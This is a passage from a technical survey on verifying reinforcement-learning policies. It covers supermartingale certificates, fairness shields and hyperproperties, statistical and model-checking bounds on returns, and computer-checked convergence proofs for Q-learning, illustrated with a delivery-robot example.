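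Clipping would solve the problem in this example. Subtracting d from the estimate of W and replacing negative results with 0 gives a function that is exactly 0 throughout the target and still falls by at least ε − 2d elsewhere. Clipping does not work in general for the second reward, because W has no margin in any state outside A and B, and its true value can vary among those states, so a single constant cannot replace it.

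Requirements that a target recurs leave the most room for error, because every state is in A or B and so every condition can hold as a strict inequality. But the guaranteed fall can still be very small. If the policy needs up to 100 steps on average to reach the target, the best discount factor for the general formula is 0.99, which gives ε = 0.0037. The network's error would then have to stay below about 0.0018 in every state of the invariant, including states that training rarely visited.

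Estimating V from sampled runs adds statistical error to the network's own error, and sampling has other limits for long-term requirements. Abate and colleagues leave open how to find and correct the errors that make a check fail. Other researchers have trained neural supermartingales for narrower requirements, such as reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. As of May 2026, however, the team knew of no method that learns supermartingales from data for omega-regular requirements in general.

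## Fairness between tasks, users and agents

The requirement that no order waits forever needed only one Streett pair because the delivery robot had at most one order at a time. With several customers, it needs one pair per customer, because a robot that keeps receiving new orders from Ann might never deliver Bob's. Most people would call that robot unfair, but "fairness" has several technical meanings, and proving that a system is fair in one sense does not prove that it is fair in another.

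| Meaning | Example | What it needs beyond a safety proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the environment | A move that can succeed does not fail forever | Evidence that the assumption is true |
| Service to every user | Bob's order eventually arrives | An argument about infinite runs, for each user |
| Equal rates between groups | Both floors get late deliveries about equally often | Counts for each group, and a period or a probability |
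| Similar treatment of similar users | Exchanging Ann's and Bob's names changes nothing else | A comparison of two runs |
| Equal shares between agents | Two robots do about the same amount of work | A separate reward for each agent, and a measure of inequality |

Marzari and colleagues include none of these in their survey's list of guarantees, and much of the work on them comes from outside reinforcement learning.

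### An assumption about the environment

Take a model with two states, "near" (one cell from the dock) and "docked". The policy always moves towards the dock, and the move either succeeds or slips. The model lists both outcomes but gives no probabilities. "Eventually docked" is false here because of the run in which the robot slips at every step. To exclude that run, engineers add a fairness assumption, which comes in two standard strengths:

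- Weak fairness: if an event stays possible from some moment on, it happens infinitely often (◇□ possible → □◇ happens).
- Strong fairness: if an event is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often, even if it is impossible in between (□◇ possible → □◇ happens).

Weak fairness is enough for the robot, because success stays possible as long as the robot is near the dock. Process 0 in Lamport's semaphore example needs strong fairness, because its chance to proceed keeps disappearing and weak fairness would let it wait forever.

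In a finite Markov chain, a separate fairness assumption is unnecessary because a transition that is available infinitely often occurs infinitely often with probability one. In a model without probabilities, fairness is an assumption about how the real system behaves. If that assumption is false, for example because a wheel has jammed, the proof no longer applies.

Assuming that the policy itself is fair is also a mistake. The robot that always waits could move right at any step, so assuming weak fairness for its own actions would lead to the false conclusion that it eventually moves.

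### Serving everyone who waits

A scheduler's policy chooses whom to serve, so service is something to prove. For each user i, the requirement is

□(waiting_i → ◇ served_i)

and it is known as starvation-freedom. It sets no limit on the wait and doesn't compare users. A policy that serves Ann within two steps and Bob after ten thousand satisfies it.

If a network fails this requirement, engineers can guard it with override rules, which replace some of its decisions. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, notes that such rules typically enforce safety but can also enforce liveness, for example that every pending job eventually gets scheduled. One rule blocks an output once after the network has chosen it n times in a row, and the system then takes the output with the next-highest score. Another blocks the output with a small probability, so that a block eventually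 happens with probability one. For the congestion controller Custard, Katz wrote a rule that blocks the previous output after ten rounds of identical inputs and outputs.

A rule that blocks repeated choices can still leave some users unserved. Suppose the network always ranks Ann's jobs first, Bob's second and Carla's third. After three of Ann's jobs, the rule forces the network to pick one of Bob's, but then the network goes back to Ann's, and Carla waits forever. A rule that protects Carla has to count how often the scheduler has passed over each job. Once a job's count reaches n, the rule blocks every other choice. If several jobs are overdue, the oldest goes first. If m users have one waiting job each and the scheduler serves one job per round, nobody waits more than n + m rounds.

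Rules can also conflict. In Katz's example, one rule forces output y₂ whenever the inputs meet a condition, while another forbids y₂ after three consecutive y₂ outputs. If the condition keeps holding, the two rules block every output and the system stops. Katz therefore recommends checking for deadlock after adding each rule.

Könighofer (2023), in *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, describes a softer kind of correction for what she calls local fairness, with traffic control as the example. The correcting program, or shield, minimises the long-run average of

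λ · c_perf + (1 − λ) · c_intf

where c_perf measures how badly the system does on the shield's objective and c_intf is the cost of interfering with the learned controller. This is a trade-off and does not guarantee service. If interference is expensive enough, the cheapest shield may leave one side road waiting at a red light.

### Equal rates over a period

Suppose a policy decides on loan applications from groups A and B, and the approval rates may differ by at most 0.1, a criterion called demographic parity. After 1,000 decisions, the policy has approved 300 of 500 applicants from A and 275 of 500 from B, a gap of 0.05. But among the first 20 decisions, it approved 8 of 10 from A and 4 of 10 from B, a gap of 0.4.

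An early gap like this needn't come from bias. If a policy ignores the group and approves everyone with probability 0.5, the gap exceeds 0.1 in about half of all runs after ten applicants from each group, and in about 0.14% of runs after 500 from each. A target can even be impossible to meet after only a few decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of an acceptance rate that must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. After four candidates, the only possible rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the requirement can only apply after a "burn-in" of enough decisions.

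The period also determines whether the property is a safety or a liveness property. "The gap is at most 0.1 after every decision from the 1,000th on" is a safety property, since a violation can be detected from a log. But "the gap settles below 0.1 in the long run" is a liveness property, because enough later decisions can outweigh any early bias.

A policy can meet the limit in every quarter and still exceed it over the year. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example, given here for periods of 100 decisions. In the first period, one person from group A and 99 from group B apply, and the policy rejects them all. In the second, 99 from A and one from B apply, and it accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period, but overall the policy has accepted 99% of A and 1% of B.

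A policy that rejects everyone also has a gap of zero, so a proof of equal rates, like a safety proof, does not show that the policy is useful.

### Shields that correct decisions

A fairness shield sits between a trained decision-maker and applicants. For each applicant, it receives their group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing that decision, and it outputs the final decision. The 2024 design computes the shield backwards from the end of the period. A history that ends within the permitted gap has a remaining cost of 0, and one that ends outside it has infinite cost. At every earlier point, the shield either follows the recommendation or changes it, whichever has the lower expected cost.

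Demographic parity depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted. Four counters can therefore replace the list of every possible history, which cuts the computation from exponential to polynomial time. Cano and colleagues computed a shield for 100 decisions in about one second, using 30 megabytes of memory. The guarantee holds in every run, however the decision-maker works. The computation needs an estimate of future recommendations, but errors in that estimate only make the corrections more disruptive.

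The team tested these shields on classifiers trained on four public datasets. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people whose recorded outcome shows they merited approval. With a shield, the classifiers never broke the limit. With a limit of 0.1, the shields reduced accuracy by an average of less than 9% in every test of demographic parity, but by an average of more than 50% for equal opportunity between men and women in the German Credit data.

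When there are several periods, the best version recomputes the shield at the start of each one. It stayed within the limit in all the test runs, but the proof applies only if enough people from both groups appear, and only about half of the equal-opportunity runs met that condition.

These shields tend to do nothing until a violation is close and then take over completely. An energy shield instead changes decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the record becomes less fair. Suppose two companies should each get half of a website's advertising slots, with 40% to 60% tolerable in the short term, and the decision-maker picks company A 55% of the time. If A's share so far is μ and lies above a chosen pivot, the shield reverses each decision for A with probability ζ(μ). The share converges to the value at which the two forces balance:

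μ = 0.55 · (1 − ζ(μ))

The designer sets ζ(0.5) to 1/11 to make it converge to 0.5. The shield then changes 5% of all decisions in the long run, which is the difference between 0.55 and 0.5.

The short-term guarantee is weaker. In this example, the general formula bounds the probability that A's share is outside the tolerable range after t decisions by 2·exp(−t/3200). This bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about the 2,200th decision. Cano and colleagues compute the probabilities for the earlier decisions directly, which is slower but exact.

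They also compared energy shields with two of the 2024 designs on 18 combinations of data and classifier. After 500 decisions, the average gap was 0.026 with energy shields, 0.036 with a shield computed once and reused, and 0.072 with one recomputed for each period. But the recomputed shield only had to keep the gap within 0.15, and it changed only about 6 decisions on average, compared with 25 for the energy shield. An organisation that only has to stay under a legal limit might reasonably prefer it.

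All these tests draw applicants from a fixed dataset, whereas a reinforcement learning policy's decisions affect who applies next. If a bank rejects many people from one group, fewer of them may apply. The 2024 shield's limit on the gap should still hold, because it applies to any sequence of applicants, but the shield might no longer be the one that interferes least with decisions. We also couldn't tell from the gap that a group had stopped applying.

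### Comparing two runs

Suppose that Ann waited six steps for her delivery and Bob nine. The log cannot show whether the robot favours Ann, because Bob's room may be further away. To find out, we need to know what would have happened with their names exchanged. A requirement that relates several runs is called a hyperproperty, and the logic HyperLTL expresses such requirements by adding "for all runs" and "for some run" to LTL. For the robot, a simple version is

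∀τ ∀τ′. swapped(τ, τ′) → □(cell_τ = cell_τ′)

If two runs have the same orders but with the names swapped, the robot must be in the same cell at every step in both runs.

To check this, engineers run two copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system, a technique called self-composition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines it for a network f as the function that maps a pair (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). For a single decision, the solver then searches for two similar inputs with different outputs:

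∃ x, x′ : similar(x, x′) ∧ N(x) ≠ N(x′)

*CertiFair* (2022) uses such a product of two networks to verify, with standard techniques, that similar people get similar decisions. The product has twice as many neurons as a single network, which can square the number of cases in an exact search. Verifying k steps of the closed loop takes 2k copies of the network and two copies of the environment.

Chance makes the two runs harder to compare, because the robot's wheels may slip in one and not in the other. The engineer can give both copies the same slips, or compare the probabilities of each delivery time instead of individual runs.

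The definition of "similar" matters as much as the proof. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) warns that a network passes trivially if it never receives the sensitive attribute, but that this isn't enough to make it fair in practice. A robot that doesn't receive names could still favour Ann by favouring her room number.

Two copies are enough when the requirement covers all pairs of runs. In *HypRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) consider a harder requirement, that for every route a firefighting robot takes, some route for a medical robot rescues the victims without entering a fire zone too early. A proof must supply a suitable second run for each first run. HypRL trains policies to make such requirements more likely to hold, but does not verify that they hold.

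### Sharing between agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, usually to maximise the team's total reward. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, point out that a fleet of service robots can complete every request while one of them stays idle. They measure how evenly N agents share their rewards x₁, …, x_N with Jain's index:

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²))

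With non-negative rewards, the index is 1 if all agents get equal shares and 1/N if one of the N agents gets everything. If two of three agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing, the index is 2/3.

Wang and Xie used 0.67 as the failure threshold in a game where three agents gather food. Random testing found about 4,700 failures in 18,000 episodes. They reported about 20,000 failures for their own method, which evolves new test cases from the least fair ones found so far. That is more than the stated budget of 18,000 episodes, so the count apparently includes episodes outside the budget, which makes the method's lead over others hard to interpret. One of the three agents is also more capable than the others, so an uneven split of the food is not necessarily unfair.

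FairTest can find unfair episodes but cannot prove that none exist. Other recent work builds fairness into training. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) treats a balanced workload as a constraint and adjusts the penalty for breaking it as training proceeds. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) claim in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that their method steadily improves a fairness objective and converges towards a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium can still be very unequal, so the shares still need to be checked. Proving a bound on Jain's index for a trained team would require a model of all the agents together, which is much larger than a model of one.

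### When criteria conflict

Even when two robots' rewards are known exactly, someone must choose a measure of fairness. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several, including the return of the worst-off agent and the product of all returns. Suppose one policy gives the robots returns of 9 and 3, and another gives them 5 each. The worst-off robot does better under the second policy, but the product is higher under the first, at 27 against 25.

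Group criteria can conflict more sharply. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 30% in group B. A policy approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would not, with the same t and f in both groups (a criterion called equalised odds). The approval rates then differ by

(t − f) · (0.6 − 0.3)

The gap is zero only if t equals f, which means the policy approves people who would not repay as often as people who would. For a gap of at most 0.1, t can exceed f by at most one third, so a bank that wants to approve 90% of good applicants would have to approve at least 57% of bad ones. A verifier can check both criteria, but no policy can satisfy them exactly and still distinguish good applicants from bad.

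A fairness shield can treat similar individuals differently to keep approval rates close between groups. For example, two people from the same group with identical applications may get different decisions because one applied when the group's approval rate was low.

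## Guarantees on how well a policy performs

A robot can treat Ann and Bob equally and still be slow for both. To promise that it works well, its makers have to make a claim about its expected return, usually one of these:

- Threshold: the expected return from the start is at least 0.69.
- Near-optimality: the expected return is within 0.05 of what the best possible policy would earn.
- Improvement: the expected return is at least as high as that of the policy now in use.

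In general, none of these guarantees implies another. On a very slippery floor the best policy might earn only 0.3, so even an optimal robot would miss the threshold. A robot that docks one time in ten improves on one that always waits, but it still performs poorly. The delivery robot's four-move policy, which earns 0.697, satisfies all three if it replaces the waiting policy, since no route to the dock is shorter.

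### Calculating the return of a fixed policy

If the environment is a known, finite MDP, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm can calculate a policy's return. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which the model checker builds step by step. It starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. It leaves out states that the policy cannot reach, so the robot's chain covers only five of the floor's eight free cells. The model checker then solves one Bellman equation per state. Similar equations give the probability of success or the expected number of steps.

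Some policies choose their actions at random. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, handle these by averaging over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In the paper's example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state C with probability 0.8 and "down" with 0.4, so the chain moves to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The method uses only the network's outputs and doesn't analyse its weights, so it works for networks of any size.

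Gross and Spieker tested it on three small games. They compared the probability each trained policy produced with the probability produced by a version that always takes the most likely action, and with the highest probability any policy could produce.

| Game and event | Most likely action only | Policy as trained | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road | 0.70 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.70 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
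| Crazy Climber: a climber eventually has a collision | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: an agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The climber never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but as trained it is certain to collide eventually. A small chance of a bad action can add up to certainty over an unlimited run, so engineers need to check the version they will deploy.

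Building only the reachable states saved no work for the trained policies, because their random choices could lead to every state in the environment. Almost all the time went into building the chain rather than solving it. Running the network is probably the slow part, since the whole Avoidance environment took only two seconds without one.

In Freeway, the chicken earns a reward of 1 for each crossing, so its average reward is its success rate. That average was 0.78 over 100 training episodes, which again differs from the exact probability of success, 0.70.

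The method needs discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to language models that choose actions. Listing all continuous states to a fixed precision soon becomes impractical. In one test in Bacci's *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), going beyond six steps this way took more than five hours. Bacci instead groups states into regions and calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure from each region. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023) trains functions that bound the expected total reward of a neural policy when its observations are disturbed. On several control tasks, the bounds were close to the simulated results.

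### A certificate for the calculated number

Model checkers are large programs that can contain bugs and make rounding errors. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the model checker Storm to produce a certificate with each answer. A smaller program, which the team proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, can check the certificate.

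Chatterjee and colleagues' certificate for a lower bound on the probability that the robot docks includes a small proof of progress. It gives each cell two numbers, x and r. The value of x is 1 at the dock and is never higher than its average over the possible next cells. This condition alone is not enough, because the waiting robot never leaves its current cell and so satisfies it with x = 1 everywhere, which would certify that the robot is certain to dock. The certificate therefore also requires r to be finite wherever x is positive. From every such cell outside the dock, at least one possible next cell must have a value of r lower by 1 or more. No finite r satisfies this for the waiting robot, because its next cell always has the same r.

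Certificates for expected rewards work similarly. For example, an upper bound on the robot's expected number of moves relies on the same steady average decrease as the supermartingale that gave 4.4 steps.

Chatterjee and colleagues certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Problems with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. One standard algorithm produced many invalid certificates when it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because rounding broke inequalities that should have held. Exact arithmetic prevented this, and careful rounding made it less common. The smaller program does not check that Storm built the right MDP from the engineer's description.

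### When the value is only an estimate

For environments too large to solve, a neural network may estimate the value function. The Bellman residual measures how far its estimate V is from satisfying the Bellman equation in state s:

δ(s) = | E_π[ r + γ V(s′) ] − V(s) |

Let ρ be the largest residual in any state and e the largest error in V. The true value function satisfies the equation exactly, and replacing V(s′) with the true value changes the right-hand side by at most γe. Therefore e ≤ ρ + γe, and so

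e ≤ ρ / (1 − γ)

With a residual of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the error can be as large as 1. The waiting robot is an example. If V is 1 in its cell, the equation gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the residual is only 0.01. But the robot never earns a reward, so its true value is 0. An error of 1 may be acceptable if rewards arrive at every step and values range up to 100, but the bound is useless for a robot that earns a single reward of 1.

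The same bound holds for the best policy's value if the equation uses the best action in each state instead of the policy's own. A policy that always picks the best action according to V then earns at most 2ρ/(1 − γ) less than the best policy.

The bound requires the worst residual because one bad state can make every run fail. Suppose γ is 0.9, and V contains the correct values for the original delivery robot, but the robot now always jams in the cell just below the dock. The residual is 0.099 in that cell and zero in the other three cells on the route. The robot never docks, so the true value at the start is zero, not the estimated 0.697. Dividing the worst residual by 1 − γ, which is 0.1, gives a valid bound of 0.99 on this error. The average residual is 0.025, which would give a bound of only 0.25.

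*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports a similar problem with judging a policy by its share of optimal decisions. Language models wrote the weights of small policy networks without training, and Storm checked the results. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until both were done, keep at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0. In a simpler task that only required completing two jobs, another network chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but succeeded with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

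To bound the value of one policy, it is enough to check the residual on a set of states that the policy never leaves. The check must cover every state in the set, as it must when Abate and colleagues turn value functions into certificates for temporal requirements. Training usually reduces the average residual on sampled states, which does not guarantee a bound.

### What test episodes can show

Test episodes can give a guarantee without a model. Suppose a policy earns an average of 0.9 in 1,000 independent episodes, and every return lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true expected return μ that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

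μ ≥ average − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

N is the number of episodes, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039, so the expected return is at least 0.861. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 15,000 episodes. The margin does not depend on the size of the network or the number of states.

The bound applies to the average, so an individual episode can still go badly. If each episode either succeeds or fails, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a tighter bound. With 900 successes in 1,000 episodes, the true success rate is at least 0.883 at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, it takes 59 episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is at most 5%.

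*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses both bounds for buyers who can only send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions back. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy that avoids violations by ending every episode early fails the test.

The episodes must be independent, so the tester has to reset the simulator and draw a new starting state and new noise for each one. A thousand deliveries in one shift would not be independent if a worn wheel affected all the later ones. The tester must also choose the policy before the test. If a team tests 20 policies and reports the best, each policy's bound needs a confidence level of 99.75% to keep the overall level at 95%, and the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.055.

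Sometimes independent episodes are impractical to collect. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses training data, in which each step depends on earlier ones, to derive a lower bound on the policy's return. The calculation uses an estimate of the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state affects the system's later states. If that estimate is too low, the bound may be wrong.

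Returns over an infinite run cause another difficulty, because every test has to stop. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) solves this by assuming the lowest possible reward at every remaining step. If no reward is below −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the method would subtract 0.66 from the return over the first 500 steps. This works because discounting limits the possible loss. By contrast, *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot generally certify that a policy reaches its goal with probability one.

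### Judging a new policy from old data

To show that a new policy is no worse than the old one, a team can run both from the same starting states with the same noise and compare their returns. Small differences take many runs to confirm. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the new policy is better by an average of 0.02, a team using Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 pairs of episodes to confirm at 95% confidence that it is no worse.

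High-confidence off-policy evaluation avoids running the new policy at all. It uses episodes logged under the old policy and gives more weight to those that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of an episode is

w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The average of w times the return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. The environment's unknown probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in w. The logs must record how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and the old policy must sometimes take every action the new one might take. If the old robot never went up from its starting cell, its logs contain no evidence about a policy that does.

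The bounds loosen with the horizon because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose the old policy goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, while the new one goes right with probability 0.6. Each step to the right multiplies the weight by 1.2, and each step to the left by 0.8. The largest possible weight after H steps is 1.2^H, and the margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows by the same factor. With 1,000 logged episodes and returns between 0 and 1, the margins at 95% confidence are:

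| Steps per episode | Largest weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 38 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 350 |

A margin above 1 is useless here. Better inequalities use the observed spread of the weighted returns, or cap the largest weights. If returns are never negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound remains valid. But the average squared weight also grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 logged episodes of that length give about as much information as 20 episodes run with the new policy. With 200-step episodes, 1,000 logged episodes give less information than a single episode run with the new policy.

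The method therefore works best for short episodes or small changes to a policy. Some estimators avoid the long product by estimating how often each policy visits each state, or by fitting a value function to the logs. They can be much more precise, but any guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimated frequencies or that value function.

### Why optimality is harder to certify

A threshold claim concerns one policy, but a near-optimality claim also concerns every policy that nobody has tried. The policy's own return is a lower bound on the best possible return, and the engineer must add an upper bound. One way to get it is a function U that satisfies

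U(s) ≥ E[ r + γ U(s′) ]

for every state s and every action. The policy is then within U(start) − v_π(start) of the best. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates have the same asymmetry: one policy is enough to prove a lower bound on the best result, but an upper bound must hold for every action. On the delivery robot's floor, evaluating one policy takes four equations, while U must satisfy 28 inequalities, one for each of four actions in seven cells.

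For small models, it is easy to check how close a policy is to optimal. Gross used Storm to calculate the best possible success probability for tasks with up to 16,496 states, and all 18 policies written for the three main tasks came within 0.0001 of it. One task was to cross a frozen lake, where the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. The policies succeeded with probability 0.822, which is the best any policy can do but would look mediocre without Storm's calculation.

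In environments too large for this, an engineer may get an upper bound by making the problem easier. If the delivery robot's wheels never slipped, it would earn 0.729 from the start, so no policy can earn more on the real floor. If test episodes show that a policy earns at least 0.69, it is within 0.039 of the best. But on a very slippery floor, 0.729 would be far above what any policy could earn, and even the best policy would seem far from optimal. More test episodes would not help, because they would not lower the upper bound.

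### What a change in the environment removes

If the floor gets wetter and each move succeeds with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, the delivery robot's expected return falls from 0.697 to 0.680. The claim that its expected return is at least 0.69 is then false, but its policy is still optimal. If instead a new floor surface stops all slipping on the other route, up the left-hand column and along the top, the robot's expected return on its usual route is still 0.697. Its policy is no longer optimal, because the other route now has an expected return of 0.729.

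| Guarantee | What it no longer covers after a change |
|---|---|
| Model checking | An environment with different transition probabilities, or with states missing from the model |
| Bellman residual | States outside the checked set, and any state where rewards or transitions have changed |
| Test episodes | Starting states, noise or dynamics that differ from those in the test |
| Off-policy evaluation | Any change since the old policy produced the logs |
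| Near-optimality | New opportunities for other policies, even if this policy's return stays the same |

Engineers can account for some changes in advance. Storm supports interval MDPs, which allow a range for each probability (Volk, Heck and colleagues, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, 2026). If each of the robot's moves succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, its expected return is at least 0.680. For sensor errors, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on a risk-adjusted return that holds with high probability. The bound applies to a policy "smoothed" with random noise, so the original policy needs its own test.

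GS and colleagues repeat their tests at many levels of noise in the observations and actions, and map the levels at which a policy is reliable enough. Each certificate covers only its own noise level. A map with 100 levels needs 99.95% confidence at each level to give 95% confidence in the whole map.

Schnitzer and colleagues instead treat environments as random draws from an unknown distribution. They test a policy in sampled environments and bound the probability that it will reach a chosen return in a new one. In their example, a robot must survive five steps, and its probability of slipping off the track varies between environments. They sampled 250 environments and ran 1,000 episodes in each. Even if they knew the policy's exact return in each environment and it always met the target, they could only conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1.8% of new environments would fall short.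 The guarantee also requires new environments to come from the same distribution, so testing in dry warehouses gives no guarantee for a flooded one.

Even a small change to the task can invalidate an exact result. Gross took six policies that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and used Storm to check whether they would complete a third. The map, the fuel rules and the passengers' locations stayed the same. Four policies completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed in states after the second job, where the original check had stopped.

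## Verifying the learning algorithm instead of the learned policy

A team that retrains its delivery robot every night would have to repeat its checks every morning, because each guarantee covers only one policy. A proof about the learning algorithm applies to every retrained policy, and it can establish three things:

- Convergence: with endless training, the estimates approach the right values or the policy becomes the best one.
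- Rate of convergence: after a stated number of updates, the remaining error is below a stated size.
- No deterioration: each update produces a policy at least as good as the last.

The program must also carry out the updates that the theorem describes, which is a separate thing to check.

### Q-learning converges in the end

Watkins and Dayan published the classical theorem about Q-learning in 1992. It assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. With probability one, every entry in the table approaches its optimal value q*(s, a) if two conditions hold:

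- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the learning rates α₁, α₂, … of its successive updates satisfy Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

The sum of the learning rates must be infinite so that learning can correct any starting values in the table, however wrong. The sum of their squares must be finite so that randomness in the rewards eventually stops moving the estimates. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meet both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1, which is common in practice, fails the second.

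The theorem holds for any starting table. Whatever the table contains after a million steps, it will still converge if training continues, so the theorem gives no information about the policy at that point. For example, the delivery robot's table stays at zero until the robot first docks. If the program breaks ties in favour of "wait" and the team stops training before the first docking, they get the robot that always waits.

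Convergence can also be extremely slow. In a problem with one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If the estimate starts at 0, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01α. With α = 1/(t + 2)^0.8 at step t, which meets both conditions, the error falls below 5 only after about 840 million updates. With an exponent of 0.7, it takes about 3.4 million updates.

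### Proofs that a computer has checked

Convergence proofs are long, and reviewers miss errors in them. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose erratum indicates that a major result was entirely wrong, and a standard textbook whose second edition fixes a major gap in the first edition. A proof assistant prevents such errors by checking every step.

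Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used the proof assistant Coq to verify two algorithms that calculate a policy from a known, finite MDP. Value iteration starts with any estimate V₀ and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation for the best action:

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a E[ r + γ V_n(s′) ]

The proof shows that each sweep over the states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the estimates converge to the optimal values. Vajjha and colleagues also proved that, starting from zero, V_n is exactly the best return available in n steps. For the delivery robot, the value at the start is 0 for the first three sweeps, because the robot cannot reach the dock in three moves. The value is 0.478, 0.650 and 0.689 after the next three sweeps, and it converges to 0.697. The factor γ guarantees an error below 0.01 after 44 sweeps, although six are enough here.

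The other algorithm, policy iteration, calculates the exact value function of the current policy and then switches to the action that looks best in each state. Vajjha and colleagues proved that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the algorithm must eventually stop at an optimal one.

Neither algorithm learns by trial and error, so these proofs do not have to deal with random samples. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) supplied one ingredient for that in Coq, a theorem by Dvoretzky about noisy updates. Zhang then completed a convergence proof for Q-learning in another proof assistant, Lean. It covers a table with finitely many states and actions under these conditions:

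- A fixed policy chooses the actions during training.
- Under that policy, every state-action pair can eventually follow every other, and the pairs do not recur in a rigid cycle.
- The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The 1992 theorem lets exploration change during training, but it is usually applied with a separate visit count for each state-action pair. Zhang's version uses a single step counter for the whole table, as most programs do. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the proof method, and Zhang expects other methods could remove it.

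The delivery robot does not quite meet the conditions, because it never returns to the other cells after it docks. The team could send it back to the start after each delivery, but the optimal values would then include the rewards of later deliveries.

The proof resembles the supermartingale certificates for temporal requirements, and it uses a special case of the same theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. The quantity that falls is now the distance between the learner's table and the optimal one, rather than the robot's distance from the dock. If zₙ measures that distance, the proof shows that

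E[ zₙ₊₁ | history ] ≤ (1 − Tₙ) zₙ + C Tₙ²

where the step sizes Tₙ satisfy the same two conditions as the learning rates and C is a constant. The first term pulls the table towards the right values, and the second allows for noise. Consecutive samples depend on each other, so the proof compares the table only at widely spaced moments.

Zhang applied the same framework to linear temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of state features. The weights converge with probability one if no feature is redundant and the training data come from that policy's own runs. The resulting values may still be wrong because the features may not be able to represent the true values.

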